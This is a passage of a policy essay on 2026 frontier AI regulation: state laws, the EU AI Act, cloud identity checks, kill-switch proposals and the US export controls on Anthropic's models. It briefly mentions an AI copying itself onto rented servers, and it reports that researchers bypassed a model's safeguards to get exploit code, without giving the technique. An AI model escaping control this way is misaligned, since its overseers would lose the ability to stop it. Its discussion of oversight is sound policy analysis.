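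The law does little to protect privacy once a report reaches the state. The attorney general or the emergency office may pass the report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security, but the list doesn't include personal privacy. The reports are also exempt from California's public records law, which keeps any personal details from the public but makes it harder for outsiders to check what officials are collecting. From 2027 the emergency office must publish yearly summaries without names. A simple amendment could require developers to leave users' personal details out of ordinary incident reports, which would barely weaken the law.

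The law gives no one the power to cut off use of a model, and the emergency office can't block a release or order a company to drop a customer. But the law makes companies more open about their models without doing the same for the government agencies that use them, a gap that should interest civil libertarians. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and it doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

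SB 53 also contains signs of how it might widen. Each year, beginning with a report due by January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It must keep them aimed at models "at the frontier" and at "well-resourced" large developers, which would normally mean raising the compute threshold as training runs grow. Any change would still need a vote by the legislature. But the legislature also says in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that more legislation may then be needed. That legislation would cover models with a fixed level of capability rather than those at the frontier, so its compute threshold would have to fall.

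### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. It applies to developers with revenue above $500 million and models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like SB 53, it imposes duties only on model developers, according to CSIS.

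Illinois passed Senate Bill 315 in 2026. Like the California and New York laws, it requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. The main difference is that it also requires independent evaluation, which California and New York dropped. Auditors will see more than the published framework, and that could include users' conversations if they are checking how well the company detects misuse. They can usually do this with test prompts or with samples stripped of identifying details, so the privacy problem seems manageable if the rules on access are clear.

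The Trump administration opposes all three state laws. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the administration wants Congress to override them with a light national framework. Not all market-minded conservatives agree. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

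The European Union's AI Act covers more models. Its threshold for "systemic risk" is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and the European Commission can designate smaller models that it considers to pose equally serious risks. Since August 2025, developers have had to test these models, reduce the risks, secure the weights and report serious incidents. From August 2026, the Act as passed lets the Commission fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the limit would be €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

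According to CSIS, European regulators also look for a wider range of harms, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. Civil libertarians might welcome the inclusion of rights violations. Manipulation may be harder for them to accept, because a developer can test whether a model can help with a weapon without reading any customer's messages, but finding out whether people are using it for propaganda requires studying what they produce.

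### What a student would have to do

A student might download a large open-weight model and fine-tune it (train it a little further) on her own legal documents. If she rents one data-centre chip for 100 hours, the fine-tuning would cost $560 and take about 1.1 × 10^20 operations, on the assumptions that Sastry and colleagues used for a large training run.

| Law | What would make her a covered developer | How far below that she is |
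|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Using more than 10^26 operations herself | About 930,000 times |
| RAISE Act | The same amount, and revenue above $500 million | About 930,000 times, with no revenue |
| EU AI Act | Using more than a third of the original model's training computation | About 31,000 times, for a model trained with 10^25 operations |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Fine-tuning with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million | About 280,000 times |

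She doesn't have to report to anyone under any of these laws, and the Illinois law applies to the same class of developer as California's and New York's. The one-third rule comes from the European Commission's guidelines on modified models. Other parts of the AI Act could apply if she turned her model into a product for, say, screening job applicants, but they concern the product rather than the model's power.

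Someone who fine-tunes a copy of a 10^26-operation model does not seem to become a frontier developer under SB 53, because that definition depends on how much computing power "the person has used, or intends to use". The drafting might still alarm them, because the law counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning when it measures a model. Read alone, this would make the tuned copy a frontier model in its own right. Even if a court read the developer definition differently, they would owe only the short public report and any incident reports, and the penalty clause would not apply to them.

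These laws affect people who download a model mainly through the original developer's decisions. SB 1047 would have required the developer to consider harm from modified copies before releasing a model, which might have led it to withhold the model. SB 53 imposes no such duty of care.

### The objections that remain

Critics can fairly call parts of these laws vague. SB 53 bases its penalties on the "severity" of a violation but gives no scale. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to carrying out the law, treats as unsettled which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. Londoño and Frazier distrust this kind of discretion in Washington. It is less dangerous in SB 53, because an official who dislikes a company cannot stop its model and must persuade a court to impose even a $1 million penalty. The law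 also does not count statements made reasonably and in good faith as false. The European Commission's power to designate models deserves more of this criticism, because it lets officials extend the duties without a new law.

The objection that compliance costs protect incumbents is weak when applied to SB 53 in its present form. Writing a safety framework costs little compared with a training run of 10^26 operations. A start-up with little revenue escapes most of the duties, even if it has rich investors and no matter how large its model is. This helps competition but is worse for safety. SB 53 also creates a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to widen access, though this part of the law needs separate funding. Compulsory audits, as in Illinois, cost more and would be a greater burden on a new company.

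A better version of the complaint concerns who shapes the rules. CSIS finds that the most demanding proposals failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. The pool of experts is also small. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one has since moved to California's emergency office, one to Anthropic and one, an outside adviser, to OpenAI. None of this is improper, and few other people know enough to do the work, but it gives some support to the suspicion that governments and leading AI companies will settle the rules between them.

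### The September 2026 order and the "kill switch"

After the summer's hacking incidents, California began to reconsider ideas it had dropped. CSIS had concluded, in an analysis that runs to June 2026, that the kill switch lacked support and that none of the newer state bills contained one. Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that on September 18 Newsom revived the kill switch, along with other ideas from the bill he had vetoed.

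The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) places no new duty on any company. It told a state agency to advise the governor by November 16 on whether four changes to the law were feasible and likely to work:

- stationing independent auditors inside the laboratories of large frontier developers
- having outsiders verify the safety documents that companies already file
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular checks that it works
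- counting more kinds of loss of control as reportable incidents

EFF's response was friendlier than its record on AI regulation might suggest. *EFF Statement on California Governor's Executive Order on AI* (Alajaji, Noble and colleagues, 2026) welcomes the order as the start of a much-needed dialogue. It adds that the most immediate problems are "not about sci-fi scenarios" but about harms already happening, such as biased automated decisions in hiring. This is a disagreement about priorities, and it doesn't show that auditing an AI laboratory would invade anyone's privacy. A legislature can deal with both problems, but EFF's point has some force if a frightening but uncertain danger draws political attention away from people harmed by existing systems.

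The recommendations, released on November 18, go well beyond SB 53, according to the Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would set baseline safety standards itself, require independent testing throughout a model's development and use, and be able to limit AI systems that design their own successors. Companies would have to prepare ways to shut down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), this power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, and the deadline for critical incident reports would fall from 15 days to 48 hours.

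A shutdown law would let an official order a developer to stop running a model on its servers, without needing to know who was using it. This would add almost nothing to concerns about surveillance, but it would considerably strengthen the objection to centralized control, because everyone who relied on the model would lose it at once, whatever they were using it for. Supporters reply that somebody should be able to stop a system that is attacking other people's computers, and that a company might hesitate to switch off its main source of income. Both points are reasonable, so the details of the law matter a great deal. It could require a judge to approve the order within a few days and make the order expire unless the state renews it, or it could let one official decide what counts as an emergency.

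The plan for state standards, compulsory testing and shutdown orders came only 14 months after SB 53 was signed, which shows how quickly a narrow law can grow. Most of the new requirements would fall on large companies, and no proposal in the announcement would require them to identify users. But the announcement describes the baseline standards as binding on "all AI companies", while SB 53 applies only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The press office may have worded this loosely, but if the phrase is meant literally, the standards would cover small firms that SB 53 deliberately left out.

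California legislators can introduce bills from December 7, 2026, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on "real shutdown authority". Legislators will have to decide whether a kill switch must also work on downloaded copies of open-weight models. SB 1047's shutdown requirement covered only copies under the developer's control. Without a similar limit, no open-weight frontier model could pass a kill-switch test, and a rule addressed to a handful of companies would stop the public from downloading new frontier models.

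## Identity checks on people who rent cloud computing

A law regulating developers of frontier models works only if the government knows who they are. A company with its own huge data centre is easy to identify, but a developer can also rent chips by the hour, from another country and through an obscure company. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) therefore propose that American cloud companies establish who their largest customers are.

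### Why the renter matters

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. When Egan and Heim wrote, a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet, and no law required an American cloud company to verify a customer's identity first. They opposed a ban on such rentals because a cloud company can see how much computing a customer uses and cut off access at any moment, while the buyer of an exported chip can combine it with others where the United States can't monitor them.

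The check could also support domestic safety rules. If developers above some threshold had to follow certain safety practices, the cloud company could ask for confirmation that they were doing so before letting them start.

Egan and Heim note in a footnote that identity checks could also guard against an AI system that, like a computer worm, might try to rent machines to copy itself. The checks would confirm that each customer is a legitimate legal entity. But a copy of a finished model needs comparatively little hardware, so cloud companies would have to check small accounts as well as large ones to catch a runaway AI renting a handful of servers.

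### From sign-up to report

Under the scheme that Egan and Heim sketch, a check might run as follows:

1. The customer signs a contract, which often states how much computing it will buy. The cloud company converts the chip-hours on its bills into operations.
2. Before the customer reaches the threshold, the company collects its proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and list of directors. It also records the birth date, nationality, home address and government identity number of key staff and of anyone who controls the customer or owns at least 25% of it.
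3. The company checks these details against official registries and asks, in general terms, what the computing is for.
4. It looks for changes, such as a customer that said it would run a finished model but uses the chips as if it were training one.
5. If the customer matches a "high-risk" profile defined by the government, the company reports it. If the law forbids the sale, the company refuses.

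The profile used to flag customers deserves the closest scrutiny from civil libertarians. One suggested warning sign is conduct, specifically a request for far more computing than leading models normally need. Others are associations, such as a director's current post at a research institution in a "country of concern", so a start-up could enter a government file because one of its directors also teaches in Shanghai.

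*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) finds that billing records and basic technical data are probably enough to distinguish training from ordinary use and to estimate how large a training run is. But a cloud company can't currently verify what data a customer trained on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without direct access to the customer's code and data. The researchers hope that "confidential computing" will eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else. Until then, regulators can't verify those details without monitoring of customers' code and data.

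Heim and colleagues also want cloud companies to enforce the rules, for example by refusing to rent to a developer without a required licence or by disabling an AI system that breaks the law. The records kept on customers would then help companies deny them service. Egan and Heim call their own scheme a "flexible foundation". That flexibility is useful to regulators, but it gives anyone who distrusts future regulators a reason to object.

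### The 2024 proposal contained two duties

On January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreigners who rent American servers, as a measure against hackers. President Biden's October 2023 order also addressed large AI models, and in January 2024 the department proposed a single rule to carry out both orders. Visual Compliance's *Taking Additional Steps to Address the National Emergency* reproduces the official summary, which attributes the identity checks to Trump's order and the duties concerning AI models to Biden's.

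The duty to identify foreign customers came from the 2021 order and applied however little computing they used, even to free trials. The duty to report their large training runs came from the 2023 order. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, a cloud company would have had to report any deal it knew could let a foreign customer train a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. Knowledge included awareness of a high probability, so a company could not avoid the duty by ignoring warning signs.

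The proposal would also have let the Commerce Secretary exempt some providers, and prohibit or impose conditions on access by customers from certain countries, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024).

The department did not finalize the proposal, according to FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), an entry in a database of federal rules. When Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, the reporting duty, which would affect only a few very large customers, lost its basis. The 2021 order, which is the basis for identity checks that would affect millions of customers, remained in force. The White House (2025) named it in March in a notice about the national emergency on which it rests.

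### Finding foreigners means checking everyone

A cloud company has to check its customers to find out which are foreign. Internet addresses and payment details are weak evidence, since people can route their traffic through another country and foreigners can pay through an American company. In comments on the proposal, the Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group for cloud companies, data centres and web hosts, argued that providers would have to collect and keep information on every customer, including Americans. Because missing a foreigner could bring large fines and possible criminal penalties, a careful company would be unlikely to accept a customer's own statement of nationality.

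Any rule that excludes one class of user requires everyone else to prove that they don't belong to it. Age limits on websites, for example, require adults to prove their age. Anthropic faced the same problem with the June 2026 ban on foreign nationals.

The proposal also defined cloud services broadly. It covered any product that offered processing, storage or networks on which a customer could run software that was "not predefined", and the department's commentary added proxy services, which pass on a user's internet traffic. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition feared that this would cover blogging platforms and virtual private networks, which many people use to protect their privacy, and warned of "a license to use the Internet". The department could have ruled out much of this worst-case legal reading with a tighter definition, but ordinary people who rent a small server would still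 have faced an identity check.

Cost was another objection. The department estimated that each check would take 20 minutes and cost $39, while the Internet Infrastructure Coalition cited a survey in which banks spent between $500 and $4,500 on each review. The banks' figures probably reflect corporate clients with complicated ownership, so they are a poor guide to the cost of checking someone who rents a server. Even at $39 per check, a web host with 100,000 customers would pay $3.9 million, and most of the coalition's members are small or medium-sized businesses.

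The coalition's members had a commercial reason to object, but they could also cite the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which concluded in September 2023 that identity checks on foreign customers were unlikely to reduce abuse of American servers. That conclusion is a serious problem for a rule aimed at hackers, who may need only one cheap server and a stolen identity. It matters less for large training runs, because a customer spending hundreds of millions of dollars will find it much harder to pass as someone else.

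### How far a threshold would spare ordinary renters

A rule could ignore nationality and apply only to customers who use enough computing to train a frontier model. A customer might rent eight H100s, Nvidia's leading data-centre chip of 2023, for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds). A well-run job might achieve 40% of each chip's peak of 990 trillion operations a second, for a total of 8 × 990 trillion × 0.4 × 2.6 million, or about 8 × 10^21 operations. At that rate, the customer would need about a thousand years to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order.

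The table uses the same assumptions and the early-2024 rental price of $5.60 per chip-hour.

| What the customer rents | Operations | How far below 10^26 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip for a weekend | 7 × 10^19 | 1.5 million times | $270 |
| Eight chips for 30 days | 8 × 10^21 | 12,000 times | $32,000 |
| 1,000 chips for 90 days | 3 × 10^24 | 32 times | $12 million |
| 32,500 chips for 90 days | 10^26 | At the threshold | $393 million |

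A threshold-only rule would require only the last customer to identify itself, while a rule for all accounts would require identification from all four customers and from the blogger who rents no AI chips.

Heim and colleagues suggest that the government extend the checks to American customers at frontier scale. On its own, this would affect far fewer people than a rule for foreigners, although it sounds more intrusive. Only customers above the threshold would have to identify themselves, so those below it would not have to prove their nationality.

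A developer could try to split a training run among several accounts or cloud companies. Egan and Heim want the companies to share information to detect this, though American antitrust law may limit what competitors can tell each other. Civil libertarians might reasonably fear that this search would pull in small customers. But it would take about 12,000 of the eight-chip accounts to reach 10^26 operations in a month, and chips training one model normally need very fast connections to each other. Companies could start comparing accounts at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the threshold, and a month's use of one eight-chip account would still fall short by a factor of 12. They would need to reset the count from time to time, because the same customer would reach 10^23 after about a year of continuous use. Better methods of training across distant data centres would make splitting easier and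 create pressure to reduce the 10^23 figure.

A high threshold protects privacy but sacrifices some safety. Egan and Heim acknowledge that their scheme would miss smaller models that can already raise concerns about chemical weapons and cyberattacks. They reject checks on all AI computing because the government would collect too much information for it to be useful. Someone who mainly fears a lone attacker with a small model may still prefer the identity rule for everyone, because the threshold offers little protection against that attacker.

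### How the bank rules widened

Know-your-customer rules for banks have expanded a great deal. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required American banks to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day. According to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce this until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Customers began splitting up transactions to stay under the limit, a practice called structuring, and Congress made that a crime in itself. Since the 2001 PATRIOT Act amended the rules, banks have had to identify their customers, monitor accounts continuously and report suspicious activity.

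Inflation also extended the original rule to transactions worth far less in real terms, because the reporting limit stayed at $10,000 for five decades while prices rose about sevenfold. A fixed compute threshold would likewise cover more developers as training runs grow. Egan and Heim want the government and industry to review their proposed threshold regularly, and would allow it to be raised or lowered. Under the 2024 proposal, the Commerce Department could have changed the technical definition of a reportable model by publishing a notice, without asking for public comment. That is a good reason to put the threshold in a statute, or at least to require a public comment period before anyone lowers it.

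Banks also bear most of the cost of watching their customers, so that cost does little to restrain the government. Egan and Heim report that American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on compliance in 2022, nearly 180 times the 2024 budget of $229 million for the Treasury bureau that enforces these rules.

The bank rules have generally broadened over fifty years, which supports the civil libertarians, but they have occasionally narrowed. A Treasury requirement for companies to report their owners took effect in January 2024, and the Treasury exempted American companies in March 2025.

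Supporters of compute checks can reply that the cloud company, not the government, would keep most of the records, so officials could not browse through them at will. Egan and Heim would require reports only on high-risk customers. But this protects customers less than it seems to, because investigators can often get business records with a subpoena, which need not involve a judge. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that bank customers had no legitimate expectation of privacy in records held by their bank. A cloud law could require a warrant and set a date for deleting the files, whereas SB 1047 would have opened them to the attorney general on request.

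### The rules of 2026

Congress has returned to the subject through export controls. On January 12, 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). The bill would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote use of controlled technology, as it already does for exports. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) notes that the department would decide which items, countries and users to cover. If it wrote a broad rule about foreign users, cloud companies would again have to work out who was foreign. A Senate version was still awaiting a vote at the end of July. In mid-November, ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported passage only by the House.

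A narrower bill, the Cloud Security Act, followed in June. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes it as allowing cloud companies to voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. This avoids compulsory checks on everyone, but it lets each company decide what looks suspicious.

The Commerce Department acted before Congress had finished. Since 2009 it had held that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A rule in force since November 19, 2026 works around that position by regulating the chips inside overseas data centres. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre that will supply significant computing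 power to companies based in China or certain other countries. Data centres must investigate their customers, including who owns them. Those already supplying that much computing power to such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 990 × 16, or 15,840, so reaching the limit would take roughly 760 H100s. Renting that many would cost about $3.1 million a month at the 2024 price. The rule also depends on where companies have their headquarters, so it does not target a foreign student renting a chip in her own name.

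Small companies may still have to identify themselves, depending on whether officials count computing power per customer or across a data centre's customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security refers to computing power supplied to "an entity", which suggests a separate count for each customer. But Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an aggregate limit on a data centre's supply to "companies" from the listed countries. On that reading, 95 Chinese customers with eight chips each would cross the limit, and the operator would need to know where even its smallest business customers are based. Companies have until January 19, 2027 to ask the department to clarify the rule.

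## Licensing of AI models and the 2026 United States export order

Licensing would require a company to get permission before releasing a model, whereas the state laws in California, New York and Illinois hold the company accountable only after release. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 white paper many of whose contributors had links to OpenAI or Google, proposed safety standards for the most capable models. To enforce them, it suggested either an authority that could punish violations or a licence to release a model, and possibly to build one.

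Jeremy Howard, a developer of open-source AI software, replied with an essay on the "age of dislightenment", in which he predicted that licensing would concentrate power and lead to surveillance of home computers. In June 2026 the US government began deciding when some frontier models could be released, although it had no licensing law. This is a partial test of his prediction.

### Howard's argument

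Howard argues that a frontier model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen. Its maker cannot guarantee that it will never do harm, because anyone who holds the weights can retrain it for a purpose the maker never tested. A regulator who insists on a guarantee therefore has to keep the weights from the public and allow access only through a restricted service such as ChatGPT.

That restriction makes the weights more valuable. Whoever holds them can fine-tune the model, study its internals and use it to build a better one, so the gap between insiders and everyone else grows. Howard expects outsiders to steal, bribe and blackmail, or to spend about $100 million on their own model, which he thought any large company could afford. Others would seek jobs at the AI companies or in the licensing office. He thinks the licensing board might become the most powerful group in the world.

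Control would then have to keep getting stricter. If officials monitor the data centres, people can train a model together on home computers linked over the internet, and Howard notes that in 2023 the world's gaming machines had more computing capacity than was devoted to AI. He argues that stopping them would require every chipmaker to build in monitoring, because anyone wanting to train in secret would buy from a maker that refused. He quotes Yo Shavit, who had researched such chips and called policing people's personal computers "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds".

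This last step is the weakest, at least for a licence that covers only frontier models. Suppose a home graphics card manages 10 trillion useful operations a second on a shared training run. Even if slow connections caused no delay, a million cards would need about 116 days to reach 10^26 operations. A project that size would have organisers and probably a website, so a regulator could find it without looking into anyone's computer. But if the regulator was worried about a particular capability and lowered the threshold to 10^23 operations to cover it, a thousand cards could reach the threshold in the same time. A hobby club might manage that unnoticed, and Howard's worry about home computers would then be realistic.

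### The case for requiring permission

The white paper's argument against regulating use alone was that new abilities appear unpredictably, so a model needs thorough testing before release. Howard calls this a non sequitur because a model can't hurt anybody until someone uses it. The Hugging Face hack is a difficult case for his argument because it began in a test environment, where a rule aimed at customers' use would not have applied.

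Waiting for harm before regulating is also a poor plan if the first harm is enormous. Mark and Scher (2025) point out in *Governing AI R&D* that governments tend to regulate after a disaster. The United States, for example, created the Federal Aviation Administration after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. They think a similar delay may be fatal with AI more intelligent than people.

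On the concentration of power, supporters of licensing can reply that a few companies already hold most of it. Howard himself lists some of the reasons, including Google's unmatched data and in-house chips. A company that keeps its weights secret has all the advantages of full access with or without a licence, and a licence at least makes it accountable to a regulator.

This reply is persuasive for closed models but much less so for open-weight ones, which spread the power that Howard worries about. The white paper suggested that it might be prudent not to open-source potentially dangerous capabilities until safe deployment was "demonstrably feasible". Nobody can demonstrate that a downloaded model will never be retrained for harm, so a strict licence could amount to a ban on releasing open weights.

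Howard also thought there was plenty of time, citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative general AI by 2043 below 1%. Within three years, Anthropic described its Mythos 5 model as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts.

### The order of June 2

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, traces the June order to Anthropic's announcement in April that an earlier Mythos model had unusual hacking abilities. President Trump signed the order, Executive Order 14409, on June 2. Much of it concerns the security of government computers. Its section on AI models gave agencies 60 days to design a "voluntary framework" with developers (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

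Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, with the help of a classified test of hacking ability. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", which the developer can help choose. The public may wait longer than a month because these partners get the model first. The process does not require a company to identify its ordinary users.

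The order also says that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A critic quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* says the order sets up the infrastructure for licensing anyway, and that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days. The critic also called the secrecy "egregious", since most employees of AI laboratories have no security clearance and could not learn how the process worked.

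### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable was available to the public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive work. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, that required a licence before any foreign national, in any country, could use either model and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times.

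The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company shut out everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality immediately. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objects that officials had recalled a product over one narrow flaw when hundreds of millions of people used it. But the company says that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set by statute.

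Lutnick did not explain the danger in his letter, which was prompted by a report from Amazon researchers. They had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and write code to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same code. Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to play down the danger, but it also says that testers from the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

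A government has some reason to act before the analysis is finished when it hears that the safeguards around a powerful hacking tool have been broken. The choice of export law is harder to defend. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology. In its letter, the department also assumed it had a power over remote access that it had disclaimed since 2009 and that the Remote Access Security Act was meant to give it.

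Lutnick also relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied the ban to foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown warns that the same reasoning, read broadly, could cover any company that lets foreigners use an AI product over the internet. A narrower reading would limit it to models with dangerous hacking abilities. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog also argues that the export rules are a poor fit.

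Within two days, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter to Lutnick objecting to the directive, the Miami Herald reported. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have it set aside. Some European lawmakers called the US government's ability to cut off access a "kill switch". The term was fair in one respect, because one official's letter had ended access worldwide without a hearing.

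### The conditions for their return

On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of organisations to use Mythos again. Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* that the exemption included foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Access therefore depended on a person's employer rather than their nationality. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable became available to the public again on July 1.

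No announced condition of the return involved checking users' identity or nationality. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Lutnick's letter recorded that Anthropic had agreed to three things:

- to look for security risks and deal with them
- to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- to report malicious activity to the government

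He kept the power to reimpose the controls. Anthropic's published commitments add earlier government access to new models, joint research and a common industry standard, but again no identity checks.

The order did not introduce identity checks, but it still affects users' privacy. It led Anthropic to promise the government that it would report malicious activity, which requires the company to look for it. Anthropic already monitored content and kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to study attacks on its safeguards. It also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases, and admits that the filter flags harmless programming requests more often.

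### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on the same day that Lutnick eased the controls on Mythos. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) that, at the government's request, it was releasing the model first to a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Officials therefore learned who some users were, although these were early-access partners, not the general public. OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The administration approved a broad launch about two weeks later.

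OpenAI agreed to the delay, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The Center for American Progress therefore calls the framework "voluntary" in name only and the arrangement a de facto licensing system. It also says that the June 12 action contradicts the promise of no licensing. In a strict legal sense it may not, because the promise applies only to one section of the June 2 order and Lutnick used a different law, but this also means that the promise gives developers little protection.

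The agencies reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) lists what was still unknown in mid-October, including which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Protect Democracy, a group that works against the abuse of executive power, is suing to obtain the framework, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026).

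### Encryption, retaliation and secret rules

EFF compares the export order with the government's 1990s attempt to restrict encryption software. Daniel Bernstein needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written as an academic project, and he argued that this requirement kept him from teaching his own work. In cases from that period, EFF helped establish that "code is speech". It sees the same overreach in 2026, when the government again used export law to keep useful software from the public even though others were close to matching it.

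The comparison is stronger on method than on the facts. Bernstein wanted to publish his program, while Anthropic keeps its weights secret and sells access to them. An open-weight developer's position would be much closer to his. Encryption also mainly protects its user, whereas Mythos can help its user break into other people's computers. EFF probably understates that ability when it calls finding and exploiting flaws "hardly a new feat" for a language model, even if the bypass of Fable exposed nothing new.

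EFF bases its charge of retaliation mainly on an earlier dispute. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for spying on Americans. The Pentagon then designated the company a "supply chain risk", and a court temporarily blocked the sanctions. EFF presents the export controls as further retaliation, but in the end leaves open whether they were a punishment or just a misguided security measure.

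There is evidence for both readings. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the controls, and the government reportedly had no plans to impose them on other models with comparable hacking abilities, according to Lawfare. But OpenAI, which had its own Pentagon contract, also held back a model at the government's request, and Lutnick lifted the controls on Anthropic within three weeks. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have acted similarly.

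Lutnick had no published standard that applied to every company, so he could not cite one to answer a charge of favouritism. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* (2026) argues that nobody could tell a safety measure from an attempt to crush a disliked company, and calls the result the worst version of licensing.

In *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (2026), Londoño of the Cato Institute warns that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits, which puts protected expression at risk. He considers guardrails on government just as urgent as guardrails on AI. The Center for American Progress gives two hypothetical examples of what might go wrong. Officials could secretly demand changes to a model's political answers before allowing its release, or they could name one party's national committee a "trusted partner" before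 an election and leave out the other's. Outsiders would find it hard to discover either under an unpublished framework.

Dean Ball, who briefly helped to shape the Trump administration's AI policy in 2025, objects mainly to the instability of the rules. In a passage republished by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, he writes that AI is now licensed, "but the requirements change constantly and are always a secret", even to the administration itself. He adds that officials enforce them more harshly against organisations they dislike. In *Leviathan Waking* (2026), published in Hyperdimensional four days after the directive, Ball imagines a country whose officials boast that they do not license medicines, until a company announces a drug that cures cancer at one dose and kills at a slightly higher one. A government in that position will probably intervene, even if it has prepared no rules.

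### What a statute would change

Ball's story suggests that the government can intervene in model releases even without a licensing law. Just Security argued that courts would immediately block any attempt to require permits without a plausible basis in statute. But Anthropic complied with the export order the same evening, and the controls lasted 18 days. Few companies would risk criminal penalties while waiting for a court to rule.

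Mark and Scher think licensing needs clear standards, prompt decisions and court review. A law with those features would differ from the June directive at almost every stage.

| | The June 12 directive | A licence under such a law |
|---|---|---|
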